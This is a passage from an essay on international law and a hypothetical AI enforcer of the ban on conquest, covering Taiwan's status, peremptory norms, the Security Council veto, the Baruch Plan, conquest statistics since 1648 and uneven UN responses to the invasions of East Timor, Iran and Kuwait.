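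Whether the carve-out would be lawful depends on Taiwan's status. Japan took the island from China in 1895 and renounced it in the 1951 peace treaty, which did not specify who would receive it. The Republic of China has run Taiwan since 1945, and its government fled there after losing the Chinese civil war. The People's Republic has never governed the island, but has held China's seat at the UN since 1971. About a dozen states recognise the government in Taipei. The United States recognises Beijing but takes no position on who has sovereignty over the island.

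If Taiwan is part of China, as Beijing and many other governments maintain, an attack on it would continue a civil war, and Article 2(4) would not forbid it. The carve-out would then only restate the law. The rules on how armies fight would still apply, and the islanders might have a claim to self-determination.

If Taiwan is a state, an invasion would be aggression, and no agreement among the major powers could make it lawful. If the treaty creating the AI permitted an invasion as a concession to bring China in, that clause could void the whole treaty, because the parties can't remove it and keep the rest.

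Some lawyers take a middle position, arguing that the ban on force protects any territory that has long governed itself behind a stable line, even if it isn't a state. They can point to Korea in 1950, when both Korean governments claimed the whole peninsula and the Security Council still called the North's attack a breach of the peace. But Article 2(4) refers to states, and Beijing has never accepted a permanent line in the Taiwan Strait. The middle position is attractive because it would protect more than 20 million people in Taiwan despite the dispute over recognition, but no international court has settled the issue.

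The drafters could try to avoid the dispute by telling the AI to do nothing if fighting breaks out over Taiwan, since failing to stop an invasion is not the same as authorising it. But if the AI let Chinese forces cross the strait and then stopped American or Japanese forces from coming to Taiwan's aid, it would be protecting the invasion. To stay neutral, it would have to let both sides fight one of the most dangerous wars it was meant to prevent.

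### Changing a peremptory norm

Peremptory status matters most to weak states. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, which was excluded from the talks. In 1963 the Netherlands cited the Munich agreement as one of the few treaties that had come to be regarded as contrary to international public order. Such examples are so rare that the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, quoted by the International Law Commission, asked whether the Vienna Convention's rule voiding such treaties had been "an outright flop". But governments may make fewer agreements like Munich partly because they know the agreements would be void.

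Mistakes in a peremptory norm are hard to correct. States can replace the norm only with another peremptory norm, which a very large and representative majority of them must accept as peremptory. Ordinary custom often changes when some states break a rule, others copy them and objections fade. A peremptory norm can't change this way unless states also accept the new practice as peremptory, because an ordinary customary rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm never comes into existence. Near-universal agreement, perhaps in a treaty, would be the clearest way to change one.

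Adding a norm is easier, as the history of slavery shows. The Saramaka people of Suriname once promised the Dutch that they would capture and return escaped slaves. In 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that even if this agreement were a treaty, it would be void under peremptory norms that had emerged since.

It's hard to imagine states regretting entrenching the ban on wars of conquest, but they might well regret entrenching today's uncertain rules on rescuing people from mass atrocities. That is a good reason to keep the set of peremptory norms small.

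An enforcer that stopped every breach would make change harder still, because states could no longer create new custom by acting against the old rule and would have to rely on formal amendment. The night-watchman proposal would require "a consensus of the world's major powers" to change the AI's duties. Any one of those powers could then block a reform that nearly every other country wanted. If the major powers all agreed, they could remove a small state's protection against invasion without asking it.

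## The Security Council and the veto

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a decision that all the others want. This veto has kept the Council from acting in many wars. But the governments that insisted on it in 1945 were also trying to prevent another world war, and their reasons are relevant to any plan for an enforcer that nobody could block.

### From a finding to the use of force

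Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can take enforcement action under Chapter VII. This finding does not determine who broke the law. The Council usually chooses "threat to the peace", the vaguest of the three terms. In 1977, for example, it applied the term to South Africa's acquisition of arms.

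The Council may then call for provisional steps under Article 40, such as a ceasefire, that leave both sides' claims intact. Article 41 covers sanctions, which can bind every member. During the Cold War, the Council imposed sanctions on only two governments, those of Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by the research group Security Council Report. The Council does not have to try sanctions before authorising force under Article 42. In 1966 it authorised Britain to stop tankers, by force if necessary, from bringing oil for Southern Rhodesia to the port of Beira in Mozambique.

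The drafters intended Article 43 to supply the troops. Each member would sign an agreement listing the forces it would provide, their readiness and their location. A Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' military chiefs would direct them. But in 1947 the five could not agree on what each should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, so that no country could dominate the force. The others wanted each country to provide what it did best, which for the United States meant mainly ships and aircraft. The talks ended in 1948 without a single agreement. Without these agreements, the Council can't order any member to fight, though it can order them all to stop trading with an aggressor.

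### Counting the votes

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter requires nine of the Security Council's fifteen members to vote for a decision. On non-procedural matters, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since its early years, the Council has let decisions pass when permanent members abstain, although this wording seems to require all five to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. In January 2020 the Council renewed an aid operation for Syria with France voting in favour and the other four permanent members abstaining. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, notes that four permanent members had abstained on a successful draft only three times before.

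| Draft | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to Syria, January 2020 | 11–0–4 | Adopted, because no permanent member voted against |
| Deploring the invasion of Ukraine, 25 February 2022 | 11–1–3 | Blocked, because the one vote against was Russia's |
| Referring the invasion to the General Assembly, 27 February 2022 | 11–1–3 | Adopted despite Russia's vote, because the decision was procedural |
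| Ceasefire in Sudan, November 2024 | 14–1–0 | Blocked by Russia alone |
| Extending the UN mission in Western Sahara, October 2026 | 3–1–11 | Failed for lack of nine votes |

Russia vetoed an American draft supporting Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. Later that day, Russia's own draft won only three votes, so the United States did not need its veto, according to Lederer (2026) in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mandate of the 35-year-old UN mission in the territory ran out the next day.

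The five permanent members need at least four elected members to pass anything, and any seven elected members can block a draft by withholding their votes. The drafters wanted the elected members to have some influence. When they were planning a Council of eleven, Britain pointed out that a simple majority would let the five carry a decision with one elected member's vote, and the negotiators settled on requiring seven votes.

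A permanent member can also use its veto to stop the Council from treating a question as procedural, and then veto the draft itself. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto".

### The bargain of 1945

President Franklin Roosevelt envisioned a postwar order under "four policemen": the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. Winston Churchill argued for adding France, partly as a buffer against Germany or the Soviet Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (2026). At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to give each permanent member a veto on substantive matters.

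The great powers had practical reasons for wanting a veto. Every member of the League of Nations' Council could block a decision, so limiting the veto to five countries looked like an improvement. The United States had never joined the League, and the great powers wanted all of them to join its successor. They also expected to do most of the fighting needed to enforce the Security Council's decisions. In a joint statement, the conference's four sponsors said that the permanent members could not accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

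Smaller states objected that the veto contradicted the sovereign equality promised in Article 2. Some also warned that naming permanent members in the Charter would preserve the ranking of 1945 even as power shifted. They objected most strongly to a veto over peaceful settlement, where no country's troops were at risk. Australia led an attempt to remove this veto, which failed by twenty votes to ten. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his own copy of the draft. Most of the smaller states accepted the veto because they believed that defeating it would mean losing the Charter.

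### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed giving up part of the veto. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all countries for secret programmes. Violators would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The veto would remain for everything else. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

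The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps and to who would probably judge violations. It would have had to admit inspectors to its mines and factories while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Most members of the Council usually voted with Washington, so without a veto Moscow could expect to lose any vote on whether it had cheated. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed keeping the veto and banning and destroying the bombs first. American officials thought this would disarm the United States without giving it a reliable way to detect a Soviet bomb. In December the Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

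Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan. He thought the clause on punishment was a mistake, because only war, not a UN vote, could stop a great power that was determined to build bombs. Dropping the clause might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme and was unlikely to welcome inspectors on any terms. Still, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to accept punishment it could not block, and to trust that the Americans, who alone had the bomb, would disarm later. A country that led in AI would be asking for similar trust if it proposed an AI enforcer.

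### Korea and Uniting for Peace

The Council's first large military operation was possible only because the Soviet Union, a permanent member, was absent. Its delegate had been boycotting meetings since January 1950 because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat after losing the mainland. The Council found a breach of the peace on 25 June, the day North Korea invaded the South. Two days later it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack, with exactly the seven votes it then needed. The United States took command, and fifteen other countries eventually sent combat troops. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began vetoing draft resolutions on the war.

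That November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which created a way around the veto. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members can refer a crisis to the Assembly, and the permanent members cannot veto the referral. Security Council Report counts eight such referrals and five times the Assembly invoked the procedure itself. The Assembly has used it to recommend force only once, for Korea in February 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that added anything to the Council's earlier decisions.

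These recommendations work best when a powerful state is willing to back them. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed calls for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, which they were about to attack. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and the United States refused to support the collapsing pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. British and French forces left within weeks. The Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary that November, but no country was willing to force it out.

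### Who vetoes, and over what

The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives these totals up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | Vetoes on new UN members | Vetoes on peace and security | All vetoes | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
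| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Veto counts vary, but the Council on Foreign Relations puts Russia at 162 and the United States at 95 as of August 2026. In September, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of an expert panel on Iran sanctions, which had eleven votes in favour (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Russia cast a veto on Western Sahara in October.

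Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, warn that historical veto totals exaggerate how often the Soviet Union blocked action on peace and security, because they include repeated vetoes of the same countries' applications for UN membership. The Soviet Union cast most of these in response to what it saw as Western attempts to keep out socialist states. The totals also reflect which members tend to lose votes. The Soviet Union used the veto heavily when Western governments had a majority, while the United States cast its first veto only in March 1970, after decolonisation had changed the UN's membership.

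Between 2000 and September 2025, vetoes stopped 58 draft resolutions and three amendments. Nineteen of the drafts concerned the Middle East, including the Palestinian question, and the United States vetoed seventeen of them. Russia vetoed all eighteen drafts on Syria, ten of them jointly with China. Four more drafts concerned Ukraine, and most of the other subjects came up only once. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama.

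These figures exclude the "pocket veto", in which governments drop or weaken a draft because a permanent member has threatened to block it. According to Security Council Report, such threats prevented meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, but they seldom leave a written record.

### Ukraine and the veto initiative

Russia held the Council's rotating presidency when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion as a violation of Article 2(4). The Council then referred the war to the Assembly, its first such referral in forty years. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

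Russia kept its seat on the Security Council, and in September 2022 it vetoed a draft resolution condemning its annexation referendums in occupied Ukraine, which had ten votes in favour. The General Assembly later recommended an international register of the damage, which Ukraine may one day use to claim compensation. The Council of Europe created the register in 2023. But the Assembly could not order sanctions, so each government decided for itself whether to impose them, and most did not.

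The deadlock revived a proposal that Liechtenstein and other states had been considering since before the Covid pandemic. Since April 2022, the Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The vetoing state may speak first. It doesn't have to explain its veto, but through 2025 every vetoing state chose to speak. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the measure, which placed little burden on France and Britain because they had not used the veto for more than thirty years.

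The latest veto on Iran led to such a debate on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). These meetings require governments to defend their vetoes in front of nearly every country, but they have not made vetoes rare. In 2024, permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, the most in any year since 1986.

### The duty to abstain

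Article 27(3) also contains a rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. The rule does not extend to sanctions or force under Chapter VII. A permanent member that attacks its neighbour must abstain when the Council votes on recommending negotiations, but may veto a resolution authorising force to stop the attack.

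Council members once took this rule seriously. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was one of the last to comply, in 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Permanent members rarely invoke the rule against one another, probably because others could then invoke it against them. The legal scholar Akira Kato argues that the rule still binds them because no custom or tacit agreement has ended it.

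Russia's veto of a draft resolution on Sudan has revived the argument. The draft urged Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, to stop fighting and let aid through. Russia said the draft bypassed Sudan's government and interfered in the country's affairs. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, argues that Russia should have abstained because the draft only urged and recommended, which placed it under Chapter VI, and because Russia's involvement in the war made it a party to the dispute.

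Bhattacharjee is persuasive about Chapter VI, but it is harder to show that Russia was a party. The Charter does not define the term, and several outside governments have supported one side or the other in Sudan. If arming one side were enough, the United States would have to abstain on many drafts about Israel. That might be a better rule, but the United States would resist it as firmly as Russia would. Russia is much more clearly a party in Ukraine, where its own army is fighting. It still voted in February 2022, and Norway said it should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter".

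### Attempts at reform

Changing Article 27 requires the support of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block the abolition of the veto. The only change to the Council's size came in 1965, when it gained four elected seats.

Reformers have mostly asked for voluntary restraint. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal has the support of 107 states, but no other permanent member has joined France. A separate code of conduct asks every Council member not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop such crimes. It has 130 supporters, including France and Britain. Britain insisted on the word "credible", which lets a government reject a draft by calling it politically motivated.

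The lawyer Jennifer Trahan argues that using the veto to protect genocide already violates international law, including peremptory norms. She suggests asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Sceptics point out that the 2005 agreement on the responsibility to protect created no duty to act. Even if the Court agreed with Trahan, the permanent members would still decide whether their own vetoes were valid.

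Others focus on who sits on the Council. In September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres complained of members "that themselves violate international law" and called for a redistribution of power (The New Indian Express, *Global powers that themselves violate international law sit in Security Council*, 2026). Cattafi and Peña Llanes propose adding permanent members from emerging powers, curbing the veto and strengthening the Assembly (*80 Years of Structural Crisis in Multilateralism With Deep Contradictions Still Unresolved*, 2026). A larger Council would represent the world better, but it would probably act even less often if the new permanent members also received vetoes.

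### Impunity or peace between great powers

Critics see the veto as an exemption for the strongest offenders. Russia used it over Ukraine, the United States over Panama, and Britain and France over Suez, each while its own forces were invading another country or about to do so. The permanent members also use it to protect their friends. Guterres thinks other governments see the great powers breaking the law and conclude that they can do the same.

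Defenders of the veto reply that it stops the Council from starting a war between great powers. In 2022, eleven members voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without the veto, nine votes would have been enough to authorise a war against Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons.

The Korean War gives this defence some support. The Council saved South Korea while the Soviet delegate was away. But the UN force then advanced towards the Chinese border, with the Assembly's encouragement, and Communist China, which had no seat at the UN, sent in its army. American and Chinese troops fought until 1953, and the war ended with Korea divided close to the prewar border. A veto for Communist China might have prevented this fighting, but it might also have stopped the UN from defending South Korea.

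Ukraine is weaker evidence for the veto's defenders. Other states could have joined Ukraine in collective self-defence without a Council vote. They stayed out because they feared nuclear war, and the Council's authorisation would not have removed that fear. The danger of a great war also cannot explain vetoing a call for a ceasefire in Sudan. That danger justifies a veto over the use of force, and perhaps over the harshest sanctions, but the permanent members use their vetoes far more widely.

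Yet the veto can also stop the Council from approving a conquest. The American draft on Western Sahara would have put the Council behind Moroccan sovereignty over annexed territory, but Russia vetoed it, even though Russia has annexed territory itself. Removing the veto would make it easier for the Council to approve conquests as well as to punish them.

Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, argues that the return of several great powers may let the UN overcome structural barriers to collective security. A world with several great powers fits Roosevelt's original plan better than the Cold War did. With only two blocs, nearly every war had a permanent member behind each side, whereas several powers might form different coalitions on different issues. Anderson, in *United Nations Collective Security and the United States Security Guarantee*, argues that UN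 collective security persists because the United States has offered much of the world a parallel guarantee. If that is right, the system could lose its main support as American dominance fades.

The voting record so far supports Anderson's pessimism. Vetoes blocked only ten drafts in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, but 37 between 2015 and 2024. All fifteen Chinese vetoes from 2007 to 2025 were cast alongside Russia, which looks more like a bloc than a shifting coalition. However, the small number of vetoes in the 1990s does not prove that the Council was enforcing the rules fairly, because some governments could not risk opposing Washington.

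If the veto's main fault is that it exempts the strongest states, an AI enforcer that no state could block would end the exemption for every state except the one that controlled it. An independent AI might hold all five permanent members to the ban on force. If the United States or China controlled the AI, that country would remain exempt and the other permanent members would lose their power to block enforcement. In 1956 financial pressure made Britain give up its invasion of Egypt, which its veto had protected, but no state could put comparable pressure on a dominant enforcer.

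If the veto's main value is that it prevents great-power war, removing it would be safe only once the enforcer could defeat any rival without risking nuclear retaliation. An enforcer that overestimated its lead could start the war that the Charter's drafters were trying to avoid. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, but a state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack instead.

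## How well the rules have held, and who is punished for breaking them

A rule's record includes how often states break it (compliance), how often anyone acts against a breach (response), and whether similar breaches get similar treatment (consistency). A rule can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a town may have few burglaries because everyone has good locks, even though the police ignore most burglaries and arrest only the burglars they dislike. Hiring more officers would improve the response but not the consistency.

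### Counting conquests

Most of the data on compliance concern the seizure of land, which is hard to hide. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states had largely stopped redrawing borders by force. He listed major territorial conflicts since 1648 and recorded whether land changed hands. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, reprints the counts:

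| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed land | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Zacher found no major successful conquest between 1976 and 2000. He warned that his criteria for including a war differed before and after 1945, and he did not claim statistical significance.

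The drop in the last column shows that conquest now usually fails, not that states have stopped trying. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, object that a failed attempt also breaks the rule, and that thirteen of Zacher's forty postwar conflicts began after 1975. Forty conflicts in 55 years is also a higher yearly rate than in any earlier period in the table. But relative to the number of states, which has grown enormously, land changed hands less than half as often in the postwar period as in the nineteenth century.

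Hathaway and Shapiro used a different dataset, from the Correlates of War project. In *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (Gulf News), they calculate that the average state had a 1.33 per cent chance of suffering a conquest in any year between 1816 and 1928, equivalent to about one conquest in a human lifetime. Since the Second World War the chance has been 0.17 per cent, or one or two conquests in a thousand years. The area conquered in an average year fell from about 295,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Italy, to about 15,000.

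Critics mostly dispute what the two authors infer from these numbers. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a review of their book, points out that conquest was already declining after the 1890s, which is hidden when the years up to 1928 are treated as a single period. History News Network adds that states seized an enormous amount of land after 1928, and that the victims got it back only through the Second World War. Both points add to the doubts about the Kellogg-Briand Pact's role, but neither is a reason to doubt that the change happened.

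Counting conquests also leaves out most uses of force. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found essentially no change in the trend of the use of force over two centuries, according to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* If he is right, states still bomb and raid one another about as readily as before but take much less land, so the ban on conquest has held better than the broader ban on force.

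Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, studies the most extreme outcome, state death, which she defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Such deaths have been rare since 1945, but Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq among them, even though the United States left both countries' borders unchanged. A count of border changes therefore misses cases in which a powerful state overthrows a government without annexing its land.

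### Small grabs continue

The political scientist Dan Altman collected new data that include failed attempts and small seizures. He found only four attempts to conquer a whole state between 1945 and the invasion of Ukraine: North Korea's attack on the South, North Vietnam's defeat of the South, Indonesia's annexation of East Timor and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait (reported in Keating, *Putin's new age of conquest*, 2022). *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) shows that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His latest dataset lists 175 conquest attempts of all sizes between 1918 and 2024 (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026).

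States that take territory today usually do it by fait accompli, seizing a limited area and betting that the victim will not fight to get it back. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares this to grabbing a man's wallet instead of shooting him or demanding it at gunpoint. *Wanna conquer some territory*, in The National Interest, counts 82 land grabs since 1945 and only two cases in which threats alone won territory.

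The places seized tend to have few people and no garrison. Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than obeying a rule about territory. Taking an empty island breaks Article 2(4) as clearly as taking a province, so if governments were obeying the rule, small seizures should have declined along with large ones.

This is a strong objection to Zacher, but it does not quite show that the rule has no effect. Governments may expect others to overlook a small breach and punish a large one, just as shoplifters who take chocolate bars may still be afraid to rob a bank. If so, the rule restrains states roughly as far as others are willing to enforce it, and an enforcer that reliably reversed small seizures might deter them with little effort, at least where ownership is clear.

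### Why large conquests became rare

Nuclear weapons are the obvious rival explanation. They have probably helped to prevent war between the great powers, but most states have none and still leave their neighbours' land alone. Nuclear weapons have also failed to deter some land grabs. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982, and Altman notes that nuclear states have fought each other twice, when China and the Soviet Union clashed over a river island in 1969 and when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999.

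Trade makes conquest less attractive because a country can buy what it once had to conquer, but trade alone did not protect weak states in the past. Fazal found that African and Asian countries that had commercial agreements with imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. The embassies were a sign that the imperial power regarded the country as a legitimate state.

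Fazal gives much of the credit for upholding the ban on conquest to the United States, which came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies and treated the ban as a way to keep the world stable. *State Death*, Fazal's book published long before the present alarm, warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. On this account, a dominant state can uphold the ban while it has little interest in taking land, but the ban is at risk if that interest grows.

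Other cases show that restraint does not need a dominant state. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, because reopening one might have reopened them all. Goettlich shows that European empires took no formally established colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914, even as they brutally conquered African and Asian peoples. He calls this an "etiquette of thieves". They respected one another's possessions because each regarded the others as civilised, a status it denied to the people it ruled. A ban on conquest can therefore hold well among the states that made it without protecting anyone else.

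Researchers have tried to isolate the rule's effect statistically. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, the published version of Hensel and colleagues' study, found that general guarantees of territorial integrity reduced territorial conflict over two centuries. Treaties that banned only violent territorial gains were associated with more conflict, perhaps because states sign them where they already expect trouble. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, rather than directly from the treaties.

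Douglas Lemke studied groups that control territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland's government, as well as recognised states. According to a summary of his work by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the sovereignty norm after 1945 seems to have lowered death rates more for the unrecognised groups than for recognised states. This result is harder to explain, because the norm is supposed to protect recognised states.

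How much the rule contributed remains uncertain, because its effect can't be separated from the effects of nuclear weapons and American power in the postwar period. It probably mattered most when influential states were prepared to act on it.

Its success has also caused problems. Fazal cites research showing that secure borders freed rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire from needing an effective army, so they could concentrate on enriching themselves. *The Vanishing Peace* reports that less than a third of interstate wars since the Second World War have ended in a peace treaty, and links this to the territorial norm. Losers who expect the world to reject a conquest have less reason to give up land in a treaty, so ceasefires leave the dispute open. A minimal order that enforced borders perfectly might make both problems worse.

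### Which breaches get a response

The Security Council has found a breach of the peace in only four wars: Korea in 1950, the Falklands in 1982, Iran and Iraq in 1987, and Kuwait in 1990. It made no such finding for dozens of land grabs since 1945. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands by states in the century after 1918, of which only the Falklands seizure led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases, although collective self-defence would often have been lawful.

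In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012), Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt examined international crises from 1945 to 2002. They found that a crisis's severity and potential to escalate explained UN involvement better than the private interests of the permanent members, though those interests also mattered. *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003), by Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman, found that peacekeepers were more likely to go to civil wars with more deaths but less likely to go to countries with large armies.

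Martin Binder's *Paths to Intervention* (2015) examines how selectively the UN responded to more than thirty humanitarian crises after the Cold War. Binder scored each crisis on several conditions and looked for combinations that went with strong action, because a single cause might matter only alongside others. Great suffering was not enough by itself to bring strong action. It also mattered whether the crisis spilled over into neighbouring countries, whether the UN had already invested money and prestige in it, and whether the target state could resist intervention. Russia's wars in Chechnya killed tens of thousands of people, but the Security Council never put them on its agenda.

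In later work, Binder and Jonathan Golub found that permanent members' interests affect how quickly a civil war reaches the Council's agenda, but so do civilian deaths, effects on neighbouring countries and the wishes of the elected members.

These results are less damning than the common charge that the UN simply does what the great powers want. A fair enforcer would also consider some of these factors, since there is a good case for attending first to the wars that kill the most people. A target's military strength may be a prudent reason to hold back, but it means that the strong face less enforcement for the same conduct, a privilege the rule does not give them. Most of this research concerns civil wars, and "involvement" can mean anything from holding a debate to sending an army, so it is weaker evidence about aggression between states, where there are few cases and historians have to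 compare them one by one.

### East Timor, Iran and Kuwait

East Timor, a Portuguese colony, declared independence on 28 November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. The day before the invasion, President Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, met President Suharto in Jakarta. Declassified records show that Ford told Suharto the United States would understand and would not press him on the issue. Indonesia was a large anti-communist state, and the United States supplied most of its weapons.

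On 22 December the Security Council unanimously called on Indonesia to withdraw without delay. It repeated the call in April 1976, then dropped the subject for more than twenty years. It imposed no sanctions, and Indonesia annexed the territory in July 1976. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in his memoir that the State Department wanted the UN to prove "utterly ineffective" and that he had some success in bringing this about. A truth commission later estimated that killings, hunger and illness connected to the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths.

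Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 along a front hundreds of kilometres long, days after Saddam Hussein repudiated the 1975 treaty that settled the border. In its first resolution, six days into the war, the Security Council asked both sides to stop using force but did not call Iraq the aggressor or ask it to leave. The Council first called for a withdrawal to the border in July 1982, when Iran had driven most Iraqi forces out and was about to invade Iraq. The war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. France and the Soviet Union sold Iraq weapons, and the United States gave it intelligence.

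| | East Timor, 1975 | Iran, 1980 | Kuwait, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Indonesia | Iraq | Iraq |
| Council's first demand for withdrawal | After 15 days | After nearly 22 months | The same day |
| Sanctions on the attacker | None | None | Trade embargo after four days |
| Force authorised | No | No | After four months |

Defenders of the Council can point to differences between the cases. East Timor was not a UN member, and Indonesia claimed that Timorese parties had invited it in. Iran had called for Saddam's overthrow, the two armies had exchanged fire along the border, and Iran was holding American diplomats hostage in defiance of the International Court of Justice. Iraq also annexed all of Kuwait, whereas in 1980 it wanted only part of Iran.

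None of this explains the gap. The Council had told Indonesia to leave, so it evidently did not accept the invitation as valid. Taking hostages was a serious breach of international law, but it gave Iraq no right to invade. The two Iraqi attacks allow an unusually close comparison, because the same ruler attacked two neighbours ten years apart. In 1980 the victim was Iran, an isolated revolutionary state that both superpowers distrusted. In 1990 it was Kuwait, a friendly oil exporter next to Saudi Arabia, and the Cold War was ending. The UN Secretary-General did not report that the 1980 attack was unjustifiable under the Charter until December 1991, when Iraq had become an outcast.

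Outside states had enough power to act in these cases. The United States could have put heavy pressure on Indonesia in 1975 just by stopping arms deliveries. A far more powerful enforcer with the same preferences would have treated these victims no better.

### Enforcement without police

Most states keep to their borders without anyone forcing them to. Fazal gives several reasons: some states have no claim on their neighbours' land, some have absorbed the rule so deeply that they would not consider conquest, and others want a stable world or fear punishment, which can take several forms short of war.

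One mild pressure on states is the need to give a legal reason for their actions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials called their naval blockade a "quarantine" and sought approval from the Organization of American States before starting it. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later argued that the law had helped lead them to choose a blockade over an air strike. Sceptics think the risk of nuclear war is enough to explain the choice. Hathaway and Patrick, like the ICJ in the Nicaragua case, see such justifications as a sign that the law still has influence. They add that bad legal arguments weaken its legitimacy.

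Governments that need something from a lawbreaker generally come to trust it again, even though a reputation for breaking its word is supposed to put them off dealing with it. In August 1968 the United States was about to announce arms talks with the Soviet Union when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. It called off the announcement, but the invasion delayed co-operation by about a year, and the talks opened in November 1969 and produced a treaty in 1972.

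Refusing to recognise a conquest does the conqueror more harm over time. Only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots declared in northern Cyprus in 1983. Flights from other countries have to stop in Turkey first, and in 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU members could not accept the north's export certificates, which hurt its trade in citrus fruit. Turkish troops are still there. Most governments never accepted Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, though Australia did, and the UN kept the territory on its list of colonies. After the Asian financial crisis weakened Indonesia, the UN was able to organise a referendum in 1999, and almost four-fifths of voters chose independence.

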